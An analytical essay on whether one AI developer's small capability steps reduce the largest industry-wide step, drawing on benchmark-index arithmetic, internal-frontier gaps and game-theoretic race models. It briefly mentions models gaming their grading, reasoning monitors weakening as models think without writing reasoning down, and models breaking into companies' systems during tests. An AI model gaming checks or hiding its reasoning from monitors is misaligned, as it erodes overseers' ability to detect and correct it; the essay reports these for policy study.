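# Whether One AI Developer's Small Capability Steps Limit the Largest Step Across the Industry

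## What a capability step is and why developers try to keep it small

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release a new flagship AI model every few months, and each one can usually do more than the last. Some developers practice incremental scaling, which means deliberately keeping the improvement from one model to the next small so that problems appear while people can still manage them. But a developer can make this choice only for its own models, and the world has to cope with every developer's models at once.

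A developer can make a large jump in capability while the world sees only a small one. Suppose developer A has gone from 100 to 110 on some capability scale, two points per release. Developer B's last model scored 100, and its next one scores 112. B has improved by 12 points, but the world sees a step of only two because A's 110-point model was already out.

The *industry frontier* is the highest capability level any developer has released so far, which is 110 before B's release and 112 after it. The *industry step* is the amount by which a release raises that frontier. It is two points for B's release and zero for any model that does not exceed the frontier. The *developer's own step* is the difference in capability between a developer's new model and its previous one, which is 12 points for B. Incremental scaling keeps A's own steps small, but it is much less obvious whether it also keeps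 the largest industry step small.

These terms cover only released models. Developers also have an *internal frontier*, the most capable models they have trained but not released. GPT-4 was on OpenAI's internal frontier for more than six months in 2022 and 2023 while the company worked on its safety, and the public saw no step until the release.

### Measuring a step

A benchmark is a fixed test that many models take. A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores from 179 models. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date.

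The index gives every model one number, its capability C. Every benchmark gets two: a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, provided other models' results connect their tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, computing power or developers' names. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

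The raw numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

A gap of 8 points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later. Epoch AI found the same average gap in 2026 between the best closed models and the best ones anyone can download. How much an 8-point gain raises a model's test score depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model that climbs from 141.4 to 149.4 should go from about 30% to 70%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same climb should take a model from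 about 42% to 58%.

The gap can also be expressed as a difference in task length. Epoch AI noted that when the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. On that basis, 8 points corresponds to tasks about three times as long.

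An 8-point step can also be expressed as calendar time. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. At that rate, 8 points takes about seven months. The time may be shorter now. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, above the earlier trend.

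Two releases in November 2025 show how a developer's own step can differ from the industry step. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, scores 153.4 in a table from Epoch AI. Google's previous flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 146.2, so Google's own step was about 7 points. But OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had already reached 150.5 in October, so the industry step was about 3. Six days after Google's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. It was Anthropic's best model at the time, but its score of 149.6 was below Gemini 3 Pro's, so its industry step was zero.

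Steps this small are hard to measure well. In the same table, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 165.9, far wider than the 3-point step. Some of that error is probably common to all recent models, so the gap between two of them may be known more precisely than either score. Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026 partly for this reason. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new method has better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. However, a perfect score has no finite place on the curve above, so Epoch trims it to 99.9%, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this choice affects the results. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch refits the index. It seems wise to treat a difference of a point or two as a tie, and to compare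 only scores from the same edition.

A bigger worry is that one number cannot describe a model that is strong in one field and weaker in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. So a single release can be a large industry step in one field and no step in another. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that most generations of Anthropic's models have leaned towards software.

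The index has other gaps that matter for safety. A highly specialised model can be very capable in its own domain and still get a low score. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Finally, equal gains on the index may not add equal amounts of danger. A two-point gain could matter little at one level but a great deal at another, if it gives a model enough skill to break into computer systems.

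### The case for small steps

The best-known statements of the case come from OpenAI in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. The plan in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* was to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from each, so as to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.)

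Part of the argument for small steps is that problems show up earlier. A flaw in a weak model does limited damage, and finding it gives developers a chance to fix it before a stronger model has it too. Laboratory testing cannot fully replace real-world use. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI conceded that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, so it released new systems to a gradually widening group.

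Small steps should also make safeguards last longer, because filters, monitoring and safety training that worked on one model are more likely to work on the next if the two are similar. OpenAI used this idea in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), arguing that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. But it cautioned that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A model can also work very differently from its predecessor even if it scores only slightly higher on a benchmark index.

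The history of one safeguard partly supports this. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, and OpenAI reads it for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, the company's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that it was progressively less able to rely on this method, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. The safeguard did carry over from model to model for a while, and OpenAI could watch it weaken, but smaller steps did not prevent the decline.

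The remaining argument for small steps is that schools, courts, regulators and employers adapt slowly, and a series of modest changes gives them something concrete to adapt to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used ChatGPT's effect on education as his example in an interview published as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He thought it better to start such changes while the stakes were fairly low than to release all at once what the whole industry would have in a few years.

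Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and later ones are generally more capable. By deploying successive checkpoints from one training run, a developer could make its capability steps almost as small as it liked without training anything extra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested this in April 2023, in a proposal quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He said it would give the world "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" instead of infrequent major upgrades.

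Developers can follow the proposal without slowing down, by releasing weaker checkpoints first and the final one on the same day as before. If a rival has already released something better than the early checkpoints, those don't count as industry steps because they don't advance the frontier. Only the later checkpoints then divide up a jump that would otherwise have come all at once.

Many small releases also take more work to test than one big one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, says that more frequent deployments need evaluations that scale. If a developer tests each checkpoint less thoroughly than it would have tested one big release, it loses some of the benefit it hoped to get from small steps.

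OpenAI used gradual release as early as 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and watched for misuse in between. Its 2025 document describes this as the outsized caution of a company that still expected a sudden leap to AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. His larger complaint was that the new document tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, which would turn gradual release from a form of caution into a reason to release by default.

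### Small steps and slow steps

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, criticized the timing of OpenAI's releases. Alexander wrote that a company serious about gradual release would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 soon after. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

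The case for small steps seems to have two parts. The hope that safeguards will carry over from one model to the next depends mostly on the size of the step. Fixing problems and adapting institutions depend at least as much on the time between steps. *Pacing* means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. It differs from incremental scaling because a developer can take small steps at full speed or large steps slowly. One form of pacing is a *waiting period*, a set time during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to build more capable ones.

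OpenAI chose not to wait partly because it worried about a compute overhang. If developers hold off while computing power accumulates, whoever resumes can use it all at once and make a much larger jump. In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called an early start combined with a slow final transition the "safest quadrant". Alexander reconstructed a second reason, that a careful developer with a two-year lead can use that lead only once and should save it for the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when extra research time is most useful. That works only if the lead lasts, and Alexander doubted that it would, since rivals had matched OpenAI's earlier models within months.

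By September 2026, OpenAI's position had changed. Pachocki expected capability jumps of equal or larger size over the next few years. He wrote that the company would unilaterally hold off on further scaling if needed, but that broader interventions were required. This was one of several calls for pacing that year.

### The other developers

Whether A's restraint helps depends on who else is building models, and on how much they learn from A.

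A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches a capability level soon after the leader shows that it is possible. The delay between the two is the *follower lag*. If the lag is short, other developers soon catch up with a leader that pauses.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back after release, and other developers can build on it directly.

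*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning models from users when it released them, and Pachocki said that preventing distillation was a secondary motive.

A *surprise entrant* is a developer whose new model is much stronger than outsiders expected. Alexander's examples came from image generation, where little-known startups produced Stable Diffusion and Midjourney within months of OpenAI's DALL-E.

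One of two rival answers to the question about A and B is that A's small steps keep the steps small for everyone. Each release puts one more level of capability into public use, and other developers reach nearly the same level. By the time B's big model arrives, people have already lived with something close to it. Altman's remark about the whole industry is based on roughly this view, that the capability is coming anyway and it is better for it to arrive gradually.

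On the second answer, A's restraint leaves the large step to a developer that never chose to be careful. Suppose that keeping its steps small has also slowed A, so that its best model is at 102 rather than 110 when B releases a model at 112. The industry step is then 10 points instead of two.

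## The arithmetic of the largest step when several developers release models

Whether B's release makes a 2-point step or a 10-point one comes down to a subtraction. Write L for the capability level of a new model and F for the industry frontier just before its release. Then

industry step = max(0, L − F)

The maximum is needed because a model below the frontier doesn't move the frontier. A developer chooses L only for its own models, but it can raise F for everyone by releasing a model better than any already released. In this arithmetic, that is the only way A can make B's step smaller.

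### Smaller steps at the same speed

Suppose A keeps its speed but adds releases along the way, as in Brockman's checkpoint proposal, while its rivals release what they would have released anyway. An extra release can raise F but can't lower it, so no rival's industry step gets larger. F is always at least as high as A's previous release, so A's industry step is never larger than its own step. So if A keeps its own steps no larger than the largest industry step that would have happened without the extra releases, the largest industry step can't grow.

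That condition rules out a poorly timed split, which can make the largest step bigger. Suppose the frontier is at 150 and A gains 2 points a month. A plans a single release, a model scoring 162 in month 6, and B will release a model scoring 156 in month 5. Each release would be a step of 6 points. If A adds one early release in month 4, that model scores 158 and the largest step rises to 8 points. If A releases every month instead, its steps are 2 points each and B's model doesn't set a record.

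The largest step also has a minimum size, because the industry's steps over any period add up to the total rise of the frontier. Smaller steps at the same overall speed therefore require more record-setting releases. If the frontier rises 14 points in a year and seven releases set records, at least one of them must raise it by 2 points or more.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, developers A and B both start at 150 ECI points. B releases a model every six months, and each gains 12 points over B's previous one. A releases every month, slightly later in the month than B, so when B releases at month 6, A's latest model is from month 5.

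If A gains 2 points a month, its best model scores 160 when B releases a model that scores 162 at month 6, so the industry step is 2 points. At month 12, B releases a model that scores 174 when A's best scores 172, and the step is again 2 points. The two developers improve at the same rate, but A's frequent releases have reduced the industry step from 12 points to 2.

If A gains only 1 point a month, its best model is at 155 at month 6, so B's release is a step of 7 points. By month 12, A has reached 161, which is below B's previous model, so B's new model is a step of the full 12 points.

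| A's behaviour | B's step at month 6 | B's step at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 2 points a month, releases every six months | 12 (162 over 150) | 12 (174 over 162) |
| Gains 2 points a month, releases monthly | 2 (162 over 160) | 2 (174 over 172) |
| Gains 1 point a month, releases monthly | 7 (162 over 155) | 12 (174 over 162) |

The slow A takes steps of 1 point each, the smallest of the three. Yet by month 12 the industry's steps are back to what they would have been if A had released only twice a year.

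A milder slowdown does its damage more gradually. If A gains *a* points a month, with *a* no more than 2, the step at B's *k*-th release is

min(12, k(12 − 6a) + a)

where 12 − 6a is the ground A loses to B every six months. If A is a tenth slower than B, gaining 1.8 points a month, B's steps run 3, 4.2, 5.4 and so on, and they take four and a half years to reach 12. If A is a quarter slower, they take two years. A single delay works differently, because A loses ground only once. If A stops for six weeks and then resumes at its old speed, its models are 3 points lower than they would have been. B's step goes from 2 to 5 and stays there.

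The slower A delays some levels of capability. With the fast A, the public first gets a model at 164 in month 7, rather than at B's release in month 12. Those five extra months could greatly help researchers who are still working out how to control a 164-level model. They help a school or a regulator less, because it has nothing new to adapt to in the meantime and then gets everything from 163 to 174 on the same day. One can reasonably care more about either the delay or the bunching of levels into one release.

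Finally, suppose B makes a breakthrough and its month-6 model reaches 170 instead of 162. The step is 10 over the fast A, 15 over the slow A, and 20 if A has released nothing. A's small steps reduce B's step by the total amount A has climbed, but they don't cap it, because B's leap can be any size.

### Three conditions on the cautious developer

This works only if A has the best released model just before the rival releases its own, because only the best released model counts towards F.

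Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, up from 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both already at 169, so Google's 9-point jump was an industry step of zero. It would still have been zero if either Anthropic or OpenAI had been some months behind, because the other's model would have been at 169. A developer's contribution to smoothing is the amount by which its best model exceeds everyone else's, and this is often zero when there are many competitors. The example with only A and B therefore exaggerates both the benefit of A's small steps and the harm of A slowing down.

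The field seems to be crowded. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay very substantial, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At 14 points a year, six weeks is about 1.6 points. The true loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought that the delay would slow capabilities less than a 14-day waiting period that Anthropic applied to every new model.

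A also has to release what it builds. If only A's employees can use its 160 model, F stays at 150, and B's 162 model is then a 12-point step. Releases can be partial. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13, so for 13 days the partners had a better Google model than the public did. The public date is probably the one that matters for letting society adapt.

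The last condition, that A must not speed up its rivals, is the hardest to meet. The guarantee that smaller steps can't make things worse depends on B's releases staying the same. Suppose B learns so much from A's monthly releases that it gains 15 points every six months rather than 12, while A still gains 2 a month. B's steps are then 5, 8, 11, 14 and finally 15 points. By the two-year mark, they are larger than the 12-point steps B would have made without A.

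SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* described a repeating cycle in which one company jumps ahead, and others then identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. By its measure, open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new generation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that a leading developer has more power to pull others towards good safety practices, but conceded of his own company, Anthropic, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more critical, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race too. This suggests that incentives matter as much as copying.

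A developer can try to meet the last two conditions by releasing its models and keeping its methods secret. Anthropic seems to be doing this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave outside evaluators access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This protects its methods, but anyone with access to a released model can still study its outputs, and rivals learn from the release that the level is reachable. The redactions also have a downside for safety, because they keep the evidence from outside researchers who might want to check it.

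### The step that B's own safety team faces

In the second row of the table, the industry step at month 6 is only 2 points, but B's safety team has to deal with a model 12 points above the last one it released. At the early conversion rate of 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, 2 points correspond to tasks about a third longer, and 12 points to tasks about five times as long. We can therefore infer very little from the industry step about how well B's team understands its new model.

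I think how much a lesson from A's 160 model helps with B's 162 model depends mostly on whether the lesson is about what models at that level can do or about how one particular model behaves.

The first kind of lesson should carry over well. If A's model can find a certain class of software flaw, companies can patch those flaws before B's model appears. Institutions can also adapt to A's model, as OpenAI hoped they would, and be better prepared for B's. Evaluators can learn from testing A's model that an old test has become too easy, and build a harder one.

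Lessons about a model's behaviour transfer less well between developers. A's model may have learned to game its grading in some specific way, or may refuse dangerous requests because of filters that B doesn't have. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small “Analog” Models* (2025) proposes that any company releasing a frontier model also release a small version for outsiders to study, so that what they learn can improve the safety of the large one. The small model would be distilled from the large one and trained with identical data and objectives, which gives some idea of how similar researchers want two models to be before they apply lessons from one to the other. B's model is much less similar to A's, since it has different data, different training and possibly a different design.

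B can close some of this gap if A publishes its safety methods and B adopts them. Amodei's case for Anthropic depends heavily on other companies adopting its safety methods. But B has to apply A's methods to a model much stronger than any it has handled. B's experience with its own released systems stops at 150. It can use A's 160 model as a customer, but it can't see how A trained the model or look inside it.

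Working on the new model during training would help B's team. Checkpoints at 153, 156 and 159 would let the team handle the 12-point increase in smaller steps, even though B releases none of them. B decides whether this happens, and A's release schedule has no direct influence on that decision.

### The internal frontier has steps of its own

The same subtraction applies to models that developers have trained but not released. A developer's internal step is the level of its newest model minus the level of the best model it had trained before. These steps need not match the public ones.

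If A starts at 150 and its best internal model improves by 4 points a month, but each month it releases a model only 2 points better than the last release, then after six months the public has seen six small steps and has a model at 162, while A's employees have one at 174. Nothing in the public record would look alarming, but the public would see a 12-point step if A released its best model or if someone stole it and put it online.

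Such gaps do occur, as GPT-4 showed. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes another from 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 while withholding for months a different model that had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition. The version published by AI Frontiers warns that the gap could widen and that some important systems may never be released, because a company whose AI speeds up its research has a strong incentive to keep that AI to itself.

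Some AI researchers expect the same. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would keep their large base models internal, partly to stop rivals from distilling them, and sell cheaper distilled versions. The sample is small, and other participants mentioned pressures to release models, such as the need to earn money and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

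Internal steps matter even if nothing leaks. As *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, developers can use their most capable models to design and train the next ones, so a flaw in an internal model could affect its successors before any outsider has seen it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises one concern about any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or running core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. It raises a separate concern about unreleased models, because their capabilities and the damage a thief could do with them may be especially hard to assess.

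Nobody knows how capable the industry's best model is, because employees can see their own company's internal models but not those of rivals. METR's assessment of Anthropic is one of the few outside looks at a single company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that doubles its speed has to release twice as often to keep its public steps the same size. Otherwise, either the steps grow or the gap between its internal and public models does.

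### Is there much to gain from smoothing small steps?

In a 2024 post, *Staged release*, Stein-Perlman doubted that developers should start by releasing a weaker version of a model or giving it to fewer users. He pointed out that releases rarely advance the frontier substantially, and saw little need to make small jumps even smoother. He also thought gradual release would be unnecessary for a company that was good at assessing risks before release and stopping misuse afterwards, although his impression was that no company did all of this very well yet.

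He seems to be right about the typical release. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, only 13 of well over 100 models released since September 2024 set a record, and 11 of those raised the record by about 3 points or less. Splitting a 2-point step in half would achieve very little and might not be measurable.

But the case for small steps concerns the largest step, not typical releases. The other two records came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini in September 2024 (6.6 points) and o1 in December (6.0 points). A developer usually can't be sure in advance which of its releases will turn out like this, so a habit of small steps works somewhat like insurance, making no difference most of the time but helping on rare occasions.

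The o1 case also suggests that the benefit of smaller steps can be modest. OpenAI had in effect split its jump in two by releasing o1-mini first. If it had released nothing until o1, and its rivals' releases had stayed the same, Anthropic and Google would still have raised the frontier from 130 to 135.2 by mid-December, and the step to o1 would have been 7.5 points. Releasing o1-mini first therefore lowered the largest step from 7.5 to 6.6 points, a difference well within the error of the index. More checkpoints in between would have reduced the largest step further. I wouldn't rely on one case, particularly since rivals may have learned something from o1-mini, but it shows how much other developers can smooth the frontier's progress without intending to.

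Stein-Perlman made an exception to his argument for a "danger zone" where smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and he expected gradual release to become more important there. In that zone, even a 2-point step could matter if it crosses a dangerous threshold, so the case for small steps doesn't depend on preventing a rare large leap. Several models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, which suggests that this zone is no longer hypothetical for cyberattacks. A commenter on the post added that gradual release also means not publishing a model's weights straight away, which matters because a step of any size is permanent once the weights are open.

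## Game models and race experiments on how rivals respond

So far we have assumed that B releases the same models whatever A does. In practice, B may speed up when A slows down, because it now has a chance to take the lead. Or B may slow down too, because it was only racing to keep up. Several formal models address which response makes sense for B, and two experiments from 2026 put people and language models in a similar position.

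The most pessimistic model is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents and argues against. Two developers, A and B, get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In this model, A's restraint doesn't change what B does and only puts A behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes catastrophes more likely, which would hurt the winner too, and that one side can influence whether the other races.

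### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this shared danger in their model of the race. Writing in September 2026, after Amodei had called for pacing, they asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Each firm's capability grows from its starting level at the speed it chooses, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually exceed it.

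Write D for the frontier's distance above the threshold. There is no danger while D is zero or negative. When D is positive, a disaster can happen at any moment, and its hazard (the probability per unit of time) stays the same or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

profit = e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

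where α is greater than β and both are positive. Profits rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's, but if the two advance together, both earn more. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, and development itself costs nothing.

Suppose that both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they move at speed g forever, disaster never happens, and each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current rate of profit. If both race, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the figure is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is therefore worth more when

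λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard grows with D, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

Below this level, permanent pacing breaks down because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing by racing. Above it, pacing can be an equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. But racing can be an equilibrium too. If a rival is certain to race, its capability keeps rising, so a firm that slows gives up growth of (1 − g)α rather than (1 − g)(α − β). A leader gains by slowing against a rival that always races only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Between the two levels, firms can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid.

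In the *pacing profile*, the strategy that makes cooperation work, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to its most profitable distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader keeps pace with it while the rival closes the gap. When firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, keep pace with it if they are on it, and pause if they are slightly above it.

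Firms far above the threshold still race under this profile, because the wait for safety would be long and existing models stay dangerous during a pause. This result counts against the hope that developers will stop once things look bad enough, since in this model the incentive to pause is strongest before the frontier is far ahead.

The follower's full speed does no harm while it is behind, because danger depends only on the frontier.

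Pacing is easier to sustain if the hazard is higher, firms are more patient, or safety advances faster. But even very fast safety progress doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing can remain an equilibrium with g arbitrarily close to one when the hazard rises in proportion to D. Firms that cared about harm to society as well as their own profits would pace more readily.

A weak point of the model is its assumption that g doesn't depend on what the firms do. OpenAI argued for small steps because developers learn about safety from the systems they release. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar argument for racing, that alignment researchers need highly capable models to study. If that is right, pausing at the frontier also slows the threshold, and waiting helps less than the model implies.

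### What a leader gives up by slowing alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate one developer slowing down alone with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. With these values, racing is the only option if the effective hazard is below 0.5, and a leader would slow down on its own if it is above 1. They set the hazard between these thresholds, at 0.9. The leader starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and moves at half speed while its rival races, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

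If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing, and its total payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival joins it in pacing, the same formulas give about 0.370. So the leader risks losing about 1.5% for a possible gain of about 7%, and slowing raises its expected payoff if it thinks the rival has more than about a one in six chance of joining. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a lone slowdown can be a reasonable bet even when it would fail against a rival determined to race.

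However long a leader slows, it can't lower the frontier by more than its lead if its rival keeps racing. Once the rival has caught up and both are racing, the frontier is 0.1 lower than it would have been, which equals the lead that the leader gave up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model that later work builds on, gives a lead a different use. Several teams compete once to build a single transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival.

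Suppose that everyone's capability is public and the top team leads by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team holds back as long as the latter is at least as large, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If it had slowed down earlier and its lead had shrunk to 0.12, its safety level would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%. This is a formal version of the argument that Alexander reconstructed for OpenAI, that a careful developer should save its lead for the most dangerous period.

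More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. If capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and teams draw their capabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. With more teams, the gaps in capability are smaller, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead.

In both models, caution reduces the leader's lead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when caution is worth that loss. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to make its system safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes this risk but puts the state 0.15 lower on the capability scale. The choice depends on the front-runner's lead, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about who will win, and C, the harm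 from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

In Roussel and colleagues' low-uncertainty, winner-takes-all setting, a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 has an 88% chance of winning if both sides race or both pause. Their formulas imply that the front-runner should pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4, but that the laggard should keep racing against a paused front-runner until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome they call Subversion. There is no such range when the two sides are equally capable. Both race if C is below about 1.6, and between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if the other does.

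In Subversion, pausing alone cuts the front-runner's chance of winning from 88% to about 62%. It also cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because only a win by the laggard is now risky. The pause helps here both because the front-runner's lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 it loses by pausing and because the race ends when someone wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, and in that case the pause would protect people much less. Today's AI industry looks more like that case, since B can release its model whether or not A got there first.

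### What rivals can see

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm sees the other's capability at all times. They also consider internal models that become public only after a lag of length L. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a hidden lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices, so a longer lag makes secret racing more tempting. With the same illustrative numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.6 units of time under their formula, which corresponds to a hidden lead of about 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in letting outside evaluators such as METR track internal progress. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines how the speed of monitoring matters when a firm that stops can't start again.

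Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. With two teams and the same settings as before, the chance of disaster is 50% in that case and 67% if everything is public. The results seem to differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly. A team in Armstrong's model that finds a rival close behind can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond if they see a rival break away, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating.

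None of these models has releases of different sizes, which matters for incremental scaling. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability rises continuously, and the hazard depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, not on how suddenly it got there. Splitting one release into six at the same overall speed would only let rivals see progress sooner. If that works like a shorter lag, A's frequent releases could make mutual pacing easier to sustain, provided that A isn't keeping much better models to itself. This benefit of small steps would have little to do with society's ability to adapt to them.

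### When a follower can jump past

The size of B's next record also depends on whether B must match A's level first or can jump past it. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) models a laggard that must catch up with the leading technology before it can compete for the lead. If AI worked like this, a surprise entrant could never make a large industry step. A's restraint would let B catch up sooner, and B's first record would be only one step above A's.

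When a rival catches up, progress could still accelerate. Aghion and colleagues found that competition usually increases growth because firms innovate to escape it. A little imitation also almost always increases growth, because it creates more neck-and-neck competition, but too much reduces it. This is one way A's releases could make B improve faster than it otherwise would. But their result is about economic growth, and it doesn't establish how much imitation is too much for AI.

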